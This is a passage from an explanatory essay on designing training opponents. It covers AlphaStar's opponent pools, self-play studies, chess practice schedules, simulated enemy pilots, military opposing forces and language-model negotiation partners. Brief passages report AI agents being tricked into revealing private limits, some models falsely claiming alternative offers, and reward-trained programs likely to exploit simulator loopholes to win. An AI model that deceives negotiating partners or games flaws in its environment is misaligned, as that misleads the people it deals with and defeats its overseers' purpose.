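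The first rule was AlphaStar's default, but the reason for it doesn't apply well to teaching people. Vinyals and colleagues wanted a program that no opponent could beat, so a rare strategy that defeated it deserved a lot of attention even if the average result was good. They could also tolerate the losses, since each learner played 16,000 games at once. A person on the squared rule would play half their games against an opponent who takes 91 per cent of the points. Even Vinyals and colleagues switched to x(1 − x) for struggling learners, because always facing the hardest opponents can waste games on ones that are much too strong.

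The main learners played 35 per cent of their games against current versions, 50 per cent against the weighted pool, and 15 per cent against past versions they could no longer beat and past "exploiters". Vinyals and colleagues compared simpler mixtures in a reduced set-up.

| How the learner's opponents were chosen | Elo rating in tests | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
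| Past versions, weighted | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

A program that practised only against its current version became nearly as strong as one that practised against the mixture, but it lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Its rating did not show this weakness.

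Exploiters are the part of AlphaStar closest to a training opponent. A main exploiter plays only against the main learners, to find weaknesses in them. Once it beats them in more than 70 per cent of games, or reaches a time limit, the system saves a copy to the pool of opponents and restarts the exploiter from a program trained on human games. Other exploiters are trained to find strategies that beat every player in the pool. Adding main exploiters raised the main learners' test rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding the others raised it to 1,824.

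Google DeepMind writes that "playing to win is insufficient" and compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by exposing that player's flaws, without trying to beat everybody else. The finished program rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, but nobody measured whether the people who played against it improved.

### What recent systems do

Weighted pools are still in use, usually with the weight x(1 − x), where x is the learner's win rate against an opponent. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) estimates x from the last 32 games against each opponent and makes 10 per cent of its draws without the weights. It keeps at most eight past versions, and to make room it usually drops the one the learner beats most often. *Elo-Evolve* (2026), a method for training language models,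 draws opponents by how close their Elo ratings are to the learner's, and one setting controls how strictly it does so.

Recent comparisons mostly support practising near one's own level. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, trained a small language model on six games, including Connect Four and Nim. Before training, it won 57 per cent of games against a random player, about half against itself, and between 5 and 35 per cent against a search program set to six different strengths. Training on the even games improved it most. The mismatched games contained fewer different moves to learn from, and those against strong opponents contained few good moves. Duplicating examples from the mismatched games to match the number from the even games made the results worse.

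*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared three ways of training a program to play the card game: against its current self, against its past versions, or only against a fixed rule-based player called Smart. The program trained against its current self won 32.5 per cent of its games against Smart, although it had not practised against that player. The program trained only against Smart won 29.9 per cent, and the one trained against its past versions won 28.8 per cent. The paper suggests that the variety of past versions might help in longer training, which would fit AlphaStar's results on forgetting.

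A person has far fewer games than these programs, so the most relevant comparison may be one with a tight limit. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, had a language model write a program to play a competitive game, watch detailed replays of its matches and rewrite it. The model could request 128 matches against programs that people had written for a university contest. The researchers compared four ways of choosing opponents in three games:

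- a ladder that started at the opponent ranked 30th and only moved up,
- the model's own choice,
- a random draw from the whole pool,
- only the four best programs.

The ladder worked best in two games, and letting the model choose its own opponents worked best in the third. Playing only the top four was worst in all three. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that repeated mismatches give a learner less feedback it can act on. They also found that facing two or four opponents between rewrites worked better than facing one or eight. A single opponent may mislead the learner, and playing eight uses up the matches before the learner has changed anything.

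A designer who matches opponents to the learner's level must still decide which kinds of opponent to include. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained programs on the card game Exploding Kittens with x(1 − x) weights, and in one version reserved at least 40 per cent of opponent selections for opponents that never changed. The programs from that version became the hardest to beat for every outsider tested, including a random player, a rule-based player and two language models. Against the other trained programs, however, they ranked on average 17.7th out of 20. They had become good at beating the kind of opponent they had practised against. Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that players with chess computers gained less from human blunders looks like a mild version of this effect in people.

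Ananda Kumar's results also show two limits of any such formula. The first is that it can only choose among the opponents in the pool. Although x(1 − x) should favour even games, the learners in five of the runs were still winning 66 to 82 per cent of their training games near the end. They had become stronger than most of the pool, and they always moved first, which is an advantage in this game. The second limit is that one rating per opponent can't represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which occurred in 15 per cent of the groups of three taken from the best 20 programs. Two opponents with the same rating may therefore give a trainee quite different practice.

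Designers who plan to use such a learning program as a training opponent should also watch how it plays. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained programs for a simple fighting game by several methods, including play against a pool of their past versions. As the programs got stronger, they became less likely to attack an opponent who stood still. Waiting may be sound play, but McDonald and colleagues point out that a game designer may not want an enemy that waits. A beginner who also waits would get no practice against it.

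### Which part of the game comes first

A curriculum can order parts of a game as well as opponents. West, Maire and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, tested the old advice to learn endings first. They trained two programs modelled on AlphaZero at Reversi and at a simplified chess variant in which kings race across the board. One program learned from whole games, while the other ignored the early moves of each game at first and included more of them as training went on. The second program improved faster early in training.

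The reason is partly specific to programs. An untrained program's opening moves are close to random, and a search from the opening rarely reaches the end of the game to correct them, so training examples from the opening contain almost no information. A player rated 1,400 already opens much better than random. West and colleagues start from the idea that people learn games from the end backwards, but they tested only programs, and they chose how quickly to add earlier moves more or less arbitrarily.

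### An opponent that corrects one fault

All of these methods choose opponents by strength. In *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents*, Ota, Tanae and colleagues (2020) instead chose opponents for human learners by how much risk the opponents took.

Each subject slid a pen forward on a tablet and back again in one quick movement. The closer they got to a line 30 centimetres away, the more points they scored, up to 100, but crossing the line scored nothing. Nobody can stop a fast movement exactly where they intend, so the best place to aim is somewhat short of the line. An aim that earns 95 points but crosses the line 30 per cent of the time averages about 67, while a safer aim that earns 88 points and crosses 5 per cent of the time averages about 84. The researchers used the spread of each subject's movements to calculate where that person should aim.

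People playing alone aimed too close to the line, and practice did not correct this. Ota and colleagues therefore had some subjects compete for points against a computer opponent over 12 rounds of ten turns each. For one group, the opponent aimed at the best point for that subject. For another, it started there and gradually became more cautious. A third group kept playing alone. The table shows how far beyond the best point the subjects aimed in the last 50 turns.

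| Opponent | Subjects | Average error towards the line | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.88 cm | 0.58 to 1.18 |
| Aimed at the best point | 9 | 0.56 cm | 0.24 to 0.88 |
| Increasingly cautious | 8 | −0.01 cm | −0.59 to 0.57 |

The opponent that played correctly helped only a little, while the one that made the opposite mistake, playing too cautiously, removed the fault on average. This was because the subjects became more cautious when the competition began, whoever they faced, and then tended to follow a bold opponent but mostly ignore a cautious one. A subject's aim moved 0.63 cm for each centimetre the opponent's aim moved over the bolder half of the opponents' aims, but only 0.21 cm over the more cautious half. The correct opponent aimed closer to the line as the subject's movements became more precise, and this drew the subject back towards the line, which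 the cautious opponent did not do.

Six more subjects faced a very cautious opponent from the start, and their error also fell to about zero. Six who only watched the cautious opponent hardly changed their aim, and neither did six who tried to beat its score without seeing it play. Competition itself seems to have mattered, although with only six subjects in each group, the experiment could have missed a fair-sized effect.

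The interval for the eight people who faced the very cautious opponent runs from −0.59 to 0.57, so their true average error could be as large as the other competing group's. A comparison across the three groups did find that they changed by different amounts. Ota and colleagues report that the improvement with the very cautious opponent carried over to playing alone, but all the tests took place during the competition or immediately after it, so the study did not measure whether the improvement lasted.

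In chess, the opponent that corrects a fault need not be the one that plays best. A trainee who attacks too early might learn more from a solid opponent that gives them no reason to hurry than from a brilliant attacker. This idea is an analogy from moving a pen, so a designer should treat it as something to try.

### A schedule to try

The schedule below is an untested proposal. Experiments on people give some support to shuffling, which helped in laboratory tasks such as Shea and Morgan's, and to the fault-correcting opponent from Ota and colleagues. The rest of the schedule comes from learning programs.

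The proposal assigns 80 per cent of the games by the x(1 − x) weights and spreads the other 20 per cent equally across the opponents, because every recent pool described above that used these weights also spread some games equally. For the 1,600 opponent, this gives 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 25, or about 27 per cent. Rounded to whole games, a month looks like this.

| Opponent's rating | Games | Expected points | What the games are for |
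|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 4 | 3.4 | Punishing mistakes and finishing won games |
| 1,400 | 7 | 3.5 | Even games |
| 1,600 | 6 | 1.4 | Lessons |
| 1,800 | 3 | 0.3 | Lessons, and plans the player has never met |

The player should score about 8.6 points out of 20, or 43 per cent, which is close to the even score suggested earlier. Programs that imitate people suit all four levels. A designer would then follow these rules:

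1. Shuffle the order of the games, with no more than two in a row at the same level. After three straight losses, play the 1,100 opponent next.
2. After every two games against the 1,600 or 1,800 opponent, review both with a full-strength engine. Then play seven short practice games against the 1,400 program, starting from positions in those two games where things went wrong. Begin with the position nearest the end of a game and work backwards.
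3. Give three of the seven even games to a style or opening that the player used to handle and has recently been losing to. Three games in twenty is AlphaStar's 15 per cent for forgotten opponents.
4. Use the other four even games to work on one fault that the reviews have turned up, and keep the same fault for the whole month.
5. Recalculate the player's rating each month and move all four opponents by the same amount.

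The second rule copies Epstein's pattern of two lessons and seven practice games, and takes its order from West and colleagues. Nine harder games a month make four pairs, and seven practice positions for each pair would give the player 28 a month, or about one a day. The programs estimated x from dozens of recent games against each opponent. A person who played the 1,800-rated program three times a month would need nearly a year to play 32 games, so the designer should calculate x from the Elo formula instead.

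The schedule takes more work to run than a single program that follows the player's rating. A designer short of time should use the single program and add the review and practice positions first.

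## Opponents for fighter pilots and military exercises

A live opponent for a fighter pilot needs an aircraft, a pilot, fuel and empty airspace, so air forces do much of their combat training in simulators, where software flies the enemy aircraft. This software serves the same purpose as the chess program for the 1,400-rated player, and researchers have tried several of the same methods on it.

Machine learning can produce enemy aircraft that instructors rate about as highly as hand-written ones, but none of the studies below measured whether pilots learned more from one kind than from the other. The view that an opponent must be free to win has strong support among military trainers, but it rests mainly on argument and experience.

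### Scripted aircraft and how pilots exploit them

A computer-generated force is a simulated aircraft or unit controlled by software. Its behaviour model is a policy, usually written by hand, that decides what it does in response to what it observes. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis on air combat simulation, describes how people write these models. A training specialist specifies what the opponent should do, an expert on the enemy's forces refines the specification, and a programmer turns it into code. All three then test and correct the result.

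The process is slow because each step has to wait for the one before, and few people can do the work. Many situations that nobody thought to specify appear only in the final tests. Meanwhile, real tactics and equipment change, and Toubman cites an estimate that only 10 to 15 per cent of behaviour models are reused. Instructors therefore have few opponents to choose from.

Many hand-written models are finite-state machines, in which the aircraft is always in one of several states, such as approaching, attacking or evading, and fixed conditions move it from one to another. If a simulated enemy always turns away from an incoming missile and turns back 30 seconds later, a pilot who notices can fire one missile early and time a second to be on its way when the enemy turns back. This would work every time in the simulator, but probably not twice against a real opponent.

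Toubman warns that predictable opponents bore trainees and tempt them to exploit the software instead of working on what the exercise is meant to teach. This would be another case of performance rising without useful learning. It is a worse problem than a chess player learning one program's habits, because a pilot who is poorly prepared for combat may be killed.

Instructors often can't fix the simulated enemy's script themselves. Experienced Swedish pilots said in interviews that the tools for writing behaviour are hard for instructors to use, and that calling in simulator engineers takes time. An operator can instead steer parts of the exercise by hand, which makes the enemy behave more sensibly but takes up time the software was supposed to save.

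### Opponents that learn from simulated fights

Toubman tried to generate the behaviour automatically with a form of reinforcement learning called dynamic scripting. The program assembles a script from a collection of weighted rules, favouring those with higher weights. It then flies a simulated fight and adjusts the weights according to the result. The finished script is much easier for people to read than a neural network.

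The first scripts could make a red (enemy) aircraft flip back and forth between attack and defence. This happened when it was attacking one blue aircraft while another attacked it, and the two blues made small movements. Toubman notes that this may even have worked well against other programs, but no human pilot flies that way. Toubman therefore changed the method to build finite-state machines, which keep the aircraft in one state at a time.

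Toubman started with four models that professionals had written for training, split them into their states, and added variants of their rules, such as a 90-degree turn in the opposite direction. Four red aircraft then fought four scripted blue ones 40 times, and another 40 times after the blue team switched to a different starting formation. The red team received a reward of 1 for defeating the blue team and 0 otherwise. The final model used the highest-weighted variant of each rule. Toubman repeated the procedure until each of the four professional models had a generated counterpart.

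These opponents were trained to maximize wins, and only against other programs. To see how they behaved against people, Toubman had 16 serving Dutch F-16 pilots, in teams of four, fight the eight models in a simulator in random order. Two teams could not stay for all eight, and a former pilot replaced one participant who had to leave partway through. The pilots did not know who or what had written each opponent. Five weapons instructors watched recordings from two teams that had fought every model and rated the opposing aircraft from 1 to 5 on nine statements. The table shows six of these statements.

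| What the instructors rated | Hand-written | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red came close enough to matter | 3.18 | 3.92 | Generated higher |
| Red reacted to the zone that blue's weapons could reach | 2.75 | 3.33 | Generated higher |
| Red threatened blue while blue was firing | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |
| Red moved realistically | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
| Red seemed intelligent | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
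| Red tested the pilots' skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |

The remaining three were also equivalent, meaning that the difference was reliably smaller than a set margin. Toubman tested for this because an ordinary statistical test may find no difference because it had too little data. For testing the pilots' skills, the margin was 0.6 points. The hand-written opponents scored about 0.2 points higher, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 lower to 0.5 higher, which is within the margin. This result is still consistent with a real disadvantage of half a point for the generated opponents.

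Toubman reads the two higher ratings as a sign that the generated opponents were more challenging, and they do seem to have put more pressure on the blue side. But the extra pressure did not raise the rating for the last statement, which is closest to the purpose of a training opponent. One instructor also said that some of the generated manoeuvres were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they brought no obvious tactical advantage.

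The similar ratings are also less surprising because the generated models were built from the hand-written ones. With just five raters, who agreed only moderately, the study is no more than a promising first test. Toubman concludes that the generated models are valid "to a moderate extent" and leaves to future research how an opponent's behaviour affects what trainees learn. If researchers could measure that effect, it could replace winning as the reward.

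### One opponent with adjustable aims

After training, a learning program usually behaves in one fixed way. An instructor who wants a more cautious enemy for the next exercise would have to train another. Källström and Heintz, in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program whose priorities people can change afterwards. It has several objectives instead of one number to maximize, and each objective has a weight:

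reward = weight₁ × event₁ + weight₂ × event₂ + …

Each event is 1 if it happened in that step and 0 if it didn't. The program also receives the weights as input. Before every training game, Källström and Heintz drew new weights at random, so the program had to learn to act under many different priorities. Changing the weights after training therefore changes its behaviour without retraining.

They tested this in a game on an 8-by-8 grid with three green items, three red and two yellow. Another program, which always went for the red items, moved around the same grid. The weights applied, in order, to collecting a green, red or yellow item and to the other program collecting one. A competitive setting was +10, +20, +10 and −20, and a cooperative setting changed only the last weight, to +20.

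Suppose the learning program can either take a red item, or take a green one and leave the red to the other program.

| Choice | Competitive weights | Cooperative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Take the red item | +20 | +20 |
| Take the green item while the other program takes the red | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 + 20 = +30 |

The program should take the red item with the competitive weights and leave it with the cooperative ones. It roughly did so over 10,000 games at each setting. The competitive version chased the red items and sometimes ran out of time to collect the rest, although the other program still got slightly more of the red ones. The cooperative version picked up only a few red items. In a second game, the weights controlled how willing the program was to cross a road full of moving cars.

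The same arithmetic could let an instructor adjust how bold an enemy pilot is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enemy aircraft has a 60 per cent chance of reaching its target and a 50 per cent chance of being shot down if it presses on. If it turns back, it has no chance of reaching the target and a 10 per cent chance of being shot down. If reaching the target is weighted +10 and being shot down −5, pressing on scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and turning back scores −0.5, so the aircraft presses on. If the instructor changes the −5 to −20, pressing on scores −4 and turning back scores −2, so it turns back.

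A weighted sum can't express every priority. Real pilots may put survival first until they are reasonably safe and only then think about the mission, whereas a weighted sum always lets a big enough gain on one objective offset a loss on another. Källström and Heintz acknowledge that this type of formula can miss some possible compromises. They also tested it without any people, and the weights don't show which enemy a particular trainee needs.

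### What pilots want at each stage

The nearest thing to evidence for that is pilots' opinion. After the Swedish interviews with three pilots, researchers surveyed 25 experienced fighter pilots from the Swedish Air Force and test pilots from Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter. The pilots rated, from 1 to 10, how important various qualities of computer-controlled aircraft were for three stages of training.

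| Stage | What the trainee practises | Opponent the pilots favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training | Flying a new aircraft and operating its systems | Predictable, and not very challenging |
| Tactical procedure training | Using sensors, data links and weapons in typical fights | Challenging, with realistic imperfections |
| Mission training | Carrying out whole missions as a team | Advanced, varied and faithful to a particular enemy's methods |

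The pilots wanted predictable opponents at first, because a clever enemy would distract someone who is still learning to work a new radar. At that stage the enemy can fly a fixed route, or the instructor can freeze everyone in place. Later, the pilots wanted opponents that could find and exploit flaws in a trainee's tactics. They still thought it important at every stage that an instructor could give an opponent fixed, repeatable behaviour.

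The pilots didn't want the later opponents to be perfect. Human role-players adapt to the trainees and sometimes make small deliberate mistakes, which they expect the trainees to exploit. The pilots wanted software to make similar mistakes, which fits the argument that a chess program's blunders should have a cause the trainee can recognise. At all three stages, they also rated it very important that somebody could explain afterwards why an aircraft had fired or turned. This is harder with a neural network than with a finite-state machine.

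Learned behaviour can also look wrong in simpler ways. In a small trial that teamed three simulator engineers with learning programs to intercept intruders, the programs turned much of the time, while the engineers more often flew straight. The reward had not discouraged hard turns. Designers can add a penalty for hard turns, or let the program choose between whole manoeuvres instead of steering from second to second.

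These views come from people who know the job well, and they suggest a sensible order. But a low rating for challenging opponents in basic training doesn't show that beginners learn less from them, and experienced people's intuitions about practice have been wrong before, as with Pyle and the card sorters.

### Tuning a sparring partner with few fights

When an opponent has adjustable settings, the designer has to find good ones, and every attempt takes a simulated fight. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Adaptive Training of Agent-based Sparring Partners for Fighter Pilots*, looked for a way to find good settings with as few fights as possible. They tuned two of their simulated pilot's 11 settings: how fast it closed in on an enemy, and how long it waited between locking on and firing. The enemy was another program, which never changed.

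Each fight lasted at most 300 seconds, and lower scores were better. A win scored the number of seconds it took. If neither aircraft was destroyed, the score was 300. A loss scored 600 minus the number of seconds survived, so a loss after two minutes scored 480.

The method, Bayesian optimization, starts with some scattered trials, 20 in this case, and fits a statistical model that estimates the score of every combination of settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. A formula then picks the next combination to try, for example by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the estimated score and choosing the lowest result. If combination P has an estimate of 220 seconds and an uncertainty of 10, and combination Q has 240 and 40, then a multiple of 1 gives 210 for P and 200 for Q. The method tries Q, which has a worse estimate but might turn out much better. It adds the result to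 the model and repeats.

The same settings can lead to a quick win in one fight and a loss in the next, so a single lucky result can misdirect the search. Israelsen and colleagues therefore tried several combinations in each round and ran each one several times. After two hours of computing, testing three combinations per round, with three fights each, gave a more accurate map than single trials, and the best settings found varied less from one search to the next. But repeating the same combination too many times made the calculation unstable and ended some searches early.

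The map showed that approaching slowly, with a moderate delay before firing, worked well. At higher speeds, the fighter could not regain its lock on the target after launching a missile that needed guidance.

For designing a training opponent, the map is more useful than its best point, which is only the setting that beats one particular program fastest. Israelsen and colleagues want opponents that suit novices as well as experts, and a designer could use the map to pick settings that usually lead to a long, close fight. However, the map describes fights against a program, and a human trainee might lose where the program won. Redrawing it for one trainee could take up to 42 hours in a simulator, since the searches ran to about 500 fights, at five minutes each, and the trainee would be improving during that time. A more realistic plan would be to start from the map made with programs and correct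 it using the trainee's own results.

### The case for letting the opponent win

Military ground exercises use an older kind of training opponent, an opposing force of soldiers, or sometimes software, that plays the enemy. Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie (2026) argue in *Want Better Training Outcomes?*, a November article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, that this force needs a real chance of winning. In their example, an opposing commander spots a weakness in the training unit's plan. Exploiting it would keep the unit from reaching the next scheduled event, so the exercise director orders the commander to hold back. The exercise stays on time, but the unit never finds out what its mistake would have led to.

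The director has understandable reasons to restrain the opposing force. The training area is booked, the equipment was hard to assemble, and several headquarters expect the exercise to cover their objectives. Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie argue that restraint limits the value of the training, and that success against a restrained enemy is weaker evidence of the unit's ability. They propose conditions under which the opposing force can act freely without wrecking the exercise, and each condition has a counterpart in software.

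The opposing commander would get a result to pursue, along with resources, information and limits, instead of a list of actions. The commander picks a plausible way to achieve it and must be able to explain that choice. A finite-state machine is close to the list of actions, while a program that plans or learns is more like the commander. Such a program's objective still matters a great deal, for the same reasons as a chess program's.

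Both sides should also have limited resources. An enemy that can replace every loss teaches the unit that its successes don't matter. The people running the exercise may set the limits to suit the trainees' level, but they shouldn't relax them when the exercise becomes inconvenient. Fixed limits are a useful way to weaken a strong program, because the opponent can still try to win. A simulated fighter with two missiles instead of six is easier to beat, and a trainee who makes it waste one has achieved something. Outcome-sensitive selection, which gives up its advantage whenever it gets ahead, is more like the director's order to hold back.

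Planners must decide beforehand what each side can know. Neither side should learn anything from the control room, and the opposing force should sometimes misread the situation, as a real enemy would. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002) describes how a large American exercise restricted information. The mentor worked on a computer with no connection to the other side's data, and filters removed the other side's true positions from the workstations that tracked the opposing force's own units. Software opponents need the same restrictions, because a program inside a simulator can easily have access to the trainee's exact position.

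Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie would also let the people in charge reject an action that depends on a software loophole, as long as they can name the agreed condition it breaks. A valid move should stand even when it embarrasses the unit in training. A single authority settles disputes, and a threat to anyone's safety justifies stopping at once. The rule on loopholes is especially important for designers of learning programs, because a program that plays thousands of fights for a reward is quite likely to find any flaw in the simulator that helps it win.

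Sometimes a legitimate move by the opposing force ends the exercise early. The director may then stop and restart it, but Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie want the director to first preserve the evidence of how the unit failed. Millennium Challenge is remembered for such a reset. The opposing force sank much of the American fleet in the simulation, and the controllers brought the ships back so that the rest of the programme could continue. Keeping a record is easy in a simulator, because the program can save the whole fight and let the trainee replay it from the decision that lost it.

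### How the Army describes its opposing force

Official descriptions mostly agree with this. The U.S. Army's *TTC Student Handbook* (2020), drawing on the regulation that governs the programme, calls for a "non-cooperative, free-thinking, and capability-based adversary". "Capability-based" means that the adversary combines abilities soldiers might meet in various real forces. *Red Diamond* (2011), from the intelligence staff of the Army's training command (TRADOC G-2), calls for a "challenging, uncooperative sparring partner" that can stress any of a unit's essential tasks. That phrase goes back at least to a 2007 field manual, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Army Intel on Opposing Force*.

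None of these descriptions gives a figure for how often the sparring partner should win. The closest is in the U.S. Army's *Donovians attack fictional country invades Fort Benning tests trainees* (2018), where a lieutenant colonel whose soldiers play the enemy on Army reconnaissance courses says that a formidable enemy brings students "near the threshold of failure". The U.S. Army's *MCTP trains Mountain Division brigade using "digital OPFOR"* describes an enemy that exists only in a computer simulation, and quotes the officer in charge of it as saying that the opposing force "is a training aid". The roles of free-thinking enemy and training aid can conflict when the enemy is about to end the exercise.

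In practice, exercises may tend to treat the opponent as a training aid. *Train to Outthink, Outmaneuver, and Outfight the Enemy* (Chang, 2022) describes opposing forces as often scripted and argues for free play instead.

The best-known figures supporting realistic opposition come from air combat. CIMSEC's *What Are We Afraid Of?*, a commentary on opposed exercises, recounts that after the US Navy founded its Top Gun school, its crews' kill ratio (enemy aircraft shot down for each one lost) rose to 12 to 1. It also cites Air Force research finding that pilots had a 60 per cent chance of surviving their first engagement and a 90 per cent chance by their tenth mission. The Air Force set up its Red Flag exercises to give pilots those first ten missions in peacetime, against an opposing force that did its best to win.

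The survival figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because pilots who die early are missing from the later average. Suppose half of all new pilots have a 90 per cent chance of surviving any mission, the other half have a 30 per cent chance, and nobody ever improves. The average on the first mission is 60 per cent. By the tenth, almost all the weaker pilots are gone and the average is 90 per cent. Experience very probably did help, but these two numbers would look the same if it hadn't. The Navy's ratio has a similar problem, since equipment, tactics and opponents can change between periods of fighting. Neither figure compares an enemy that is free to win with one that is merely realistic.

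### Scripted encounters for beginners

Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie accept that an enemy trying hard to win will crush people who are still learning the basics. A novice staff, they write, may first need a scripted encounter and an instructor's help, and can attempt the same task later against active opposition. They ask only that the report on the exercise make clear where the unit had help and what it then managed alone. The Swedish pilots also preferred predictable opponents in basic training, so the two sides disagree less than the short version of the article's argument, "let the opposing force win", would suggest.

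It is still an open question when to switch trainees from a scripted opponent to one that chooses its own moves. A fixed date in the syllabus would move some trainees on too early and keep others too long against an enemy they have already worked out. Instructors could instead consider the switch when a trainee starts winning by anticipating what the script will do next. By then the trainee has probably learned what they can from the script, and an instructor can check by changing one of its behaviors. If the trainee copes with the change, they are ready for an opponent that chooses its own moves. If their results collapse, they had learned the script and need more practice on the task, with the enemy's behavior varied from one run to the next.

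## Language models as opponents in negotiation and argument

The 1,400 player also wants to ask for a raise at work. No script could cover everything they might say to their manager, but a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write fluent replies, can play the manager and answer whatever they type. Unlike a chess engine, the model is usually too easy an opponent, because companies train these models to be helpful and so the manager it plays agrees to the raise too readily.

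Firm limits on what the model may concede can keep it from conceding too much. Several trials have found that people improve after practising with such models, but most of the measured gain came from feedback rather than the practice itself.

### Role, secrets and limits

Designers build the opponent mostly by writing instructions for the model. Golann's *Essay on Whether We Can Train Bots to Become Virtual Teaching Assistants*, a law professor's account of building practice negotiators for students, is a useful guide. The first instruction tells the model whom it represents and forbids it to advise the other side. Others tell it to withhold damaging information, keep its early positions far from its final goal, and expect a minimum number of turns.

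Golann found that the model needed specific instructions. If it is told to open outside the range both sides could accept, it must also be told how far outside, such as 25 per cent above the top of the range. In one exercise, the model plays a landowner and must answer any offer below $450,000 with a price at least as far above $450,000 as the offer was below it.

The model also needs private goals. *SoCRATES* (2026), which simulates disputes, divides 100 points among the topics under negotiation and instructs the model to push on the valuable ones and give way on the rest. The model writes a short private thought before each reply and may declare an impasse.

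It can be hard to make a language model hold to a price limit in a negotiation. In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) built a negotiation coach that used GPT-4 as the practice partner. GPT-4 revealed too much when given the full description of its side, and even with a summary it retreated too quickly to its walk-away price, the worst price it could accept. The researchers therefore gave it a false walk-away price, called a subjective limit, and moved this to the real one over several turns.

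A model can also leak a limit it has been given. MIT Sloan quotes a researcher on its AI negotiation competition as saying that AI agents can "be easily tricked into revealing their private information". A safer design keeps the real limit in ordinary code and gives the model only the terms it may offer that turn.

Designers can set an opponent's manner separately from its bargaining position. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's warmth and dominance in fine steps and holding them steady, which human role-players find hard. A trainee could then face a friendly manager with no money to offer or a brusque one with plenty.

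### How easily models give way

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training may be one cause of early concessions. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer agreeable ones. The paper does not claim to have proved this explanation.

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a program for practising conflicts. Before each reply, its model chooses one of eight strategies, such as a threat, an appeal to rules or a mention of shared interests. It also scores from 1 to 5 how close the conflict is to being settled. Two of the researchers ranked replies from this version and three simpler ones without knowing which was which. A plainly prompted model offered solutions even when the user had not tried to resolve anything, and a model with only the score stayed angry whatever the user did. The full version ranked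 first overall but was no better than the plain one in the first three turns, so a designer who tries an opponent for only a couple of turns could easily miss the plain model's fault.

More recent measurements compare models with real people. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, Chen gave a language model the conversation so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model classified the real and simulated messages.

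| Customers who did not buy | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Deliberating | 21.9% | 40.1% |

For customers who did buy, the simulation was almost exactly right. Telling the model that the customer might be bored or impatient reduced the average error but hardly improved the simulation of non-buyers, because it mostly made the simulated buyers less keen to buy. A trainee would therefore seldom hear a flat no, and might learn that pressure works. After a sales pitch, 75 per cent of simulated customers deliberated, compared with 45 per cent of real ones.

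Language models can also be more polite than people. In customer-service conversations, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) counted 49.0 per cent of one model's turns as polite, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-nano kept to a strategy that favoured the seller, while GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured the buyer. The same model could therefore give in easily as one party and be stubborn as the other. Some models also falsely claimed to have alternative offers, which a designer may want to forbid.

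Further training can make a model a firmer negotiator. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer model rewarded for low prices soon made opening offers so low that sellers consistently walked away, and it later learned to open more moderately. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that training made models concede more slowly and selectively. Both methods reward the model for getting good deals, so they produce something close to a win-maximizing opponent, which has the drawbacks already described for chess.

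In argument, a language model may already be too strong an opponent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI persuaded them more than human experts did. A novice debater may therefore need a weakened model, just as the 1,400 player needs a weakened engine.

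*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tested simulated judges for lawyers rehearsing oral arguments, using a method that other designers can easily copy. The lawyer breaks courtroom decorum, provokes the judge or concedes much of the case to the other side, and a realistic judge should object. The equivalent for a pay negotiation would be a trainee who demands triple their salary, insults the manager or offers to work for less.

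### What practice adds and what feedback adds

Shaikh and colleagues also tested Rehearsal on 40 people. Everyone watched a four-minute video on conflict strategies and received a written summary. Half of them then practised with the program, which showed alternative messages and their likely effects. Finally, everyone argued over a new conflict by text chat with a researcher who did not know which group they were in.

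People who had practised made about twice as many proposals (2.9 against 1.5) and appeals to shared interests (3.0 against 1.5), and about a third as many threats (1.0 against 2.9). Their quiz scores were not significantly higher. Using a live opponent makes this a better test than most, although the opponent was a researcher who followed the same theory of conflict as the training and gave way when people repeatedly cooperated. The study also can't separate the effects of practice and feedback, because the program supplied both.

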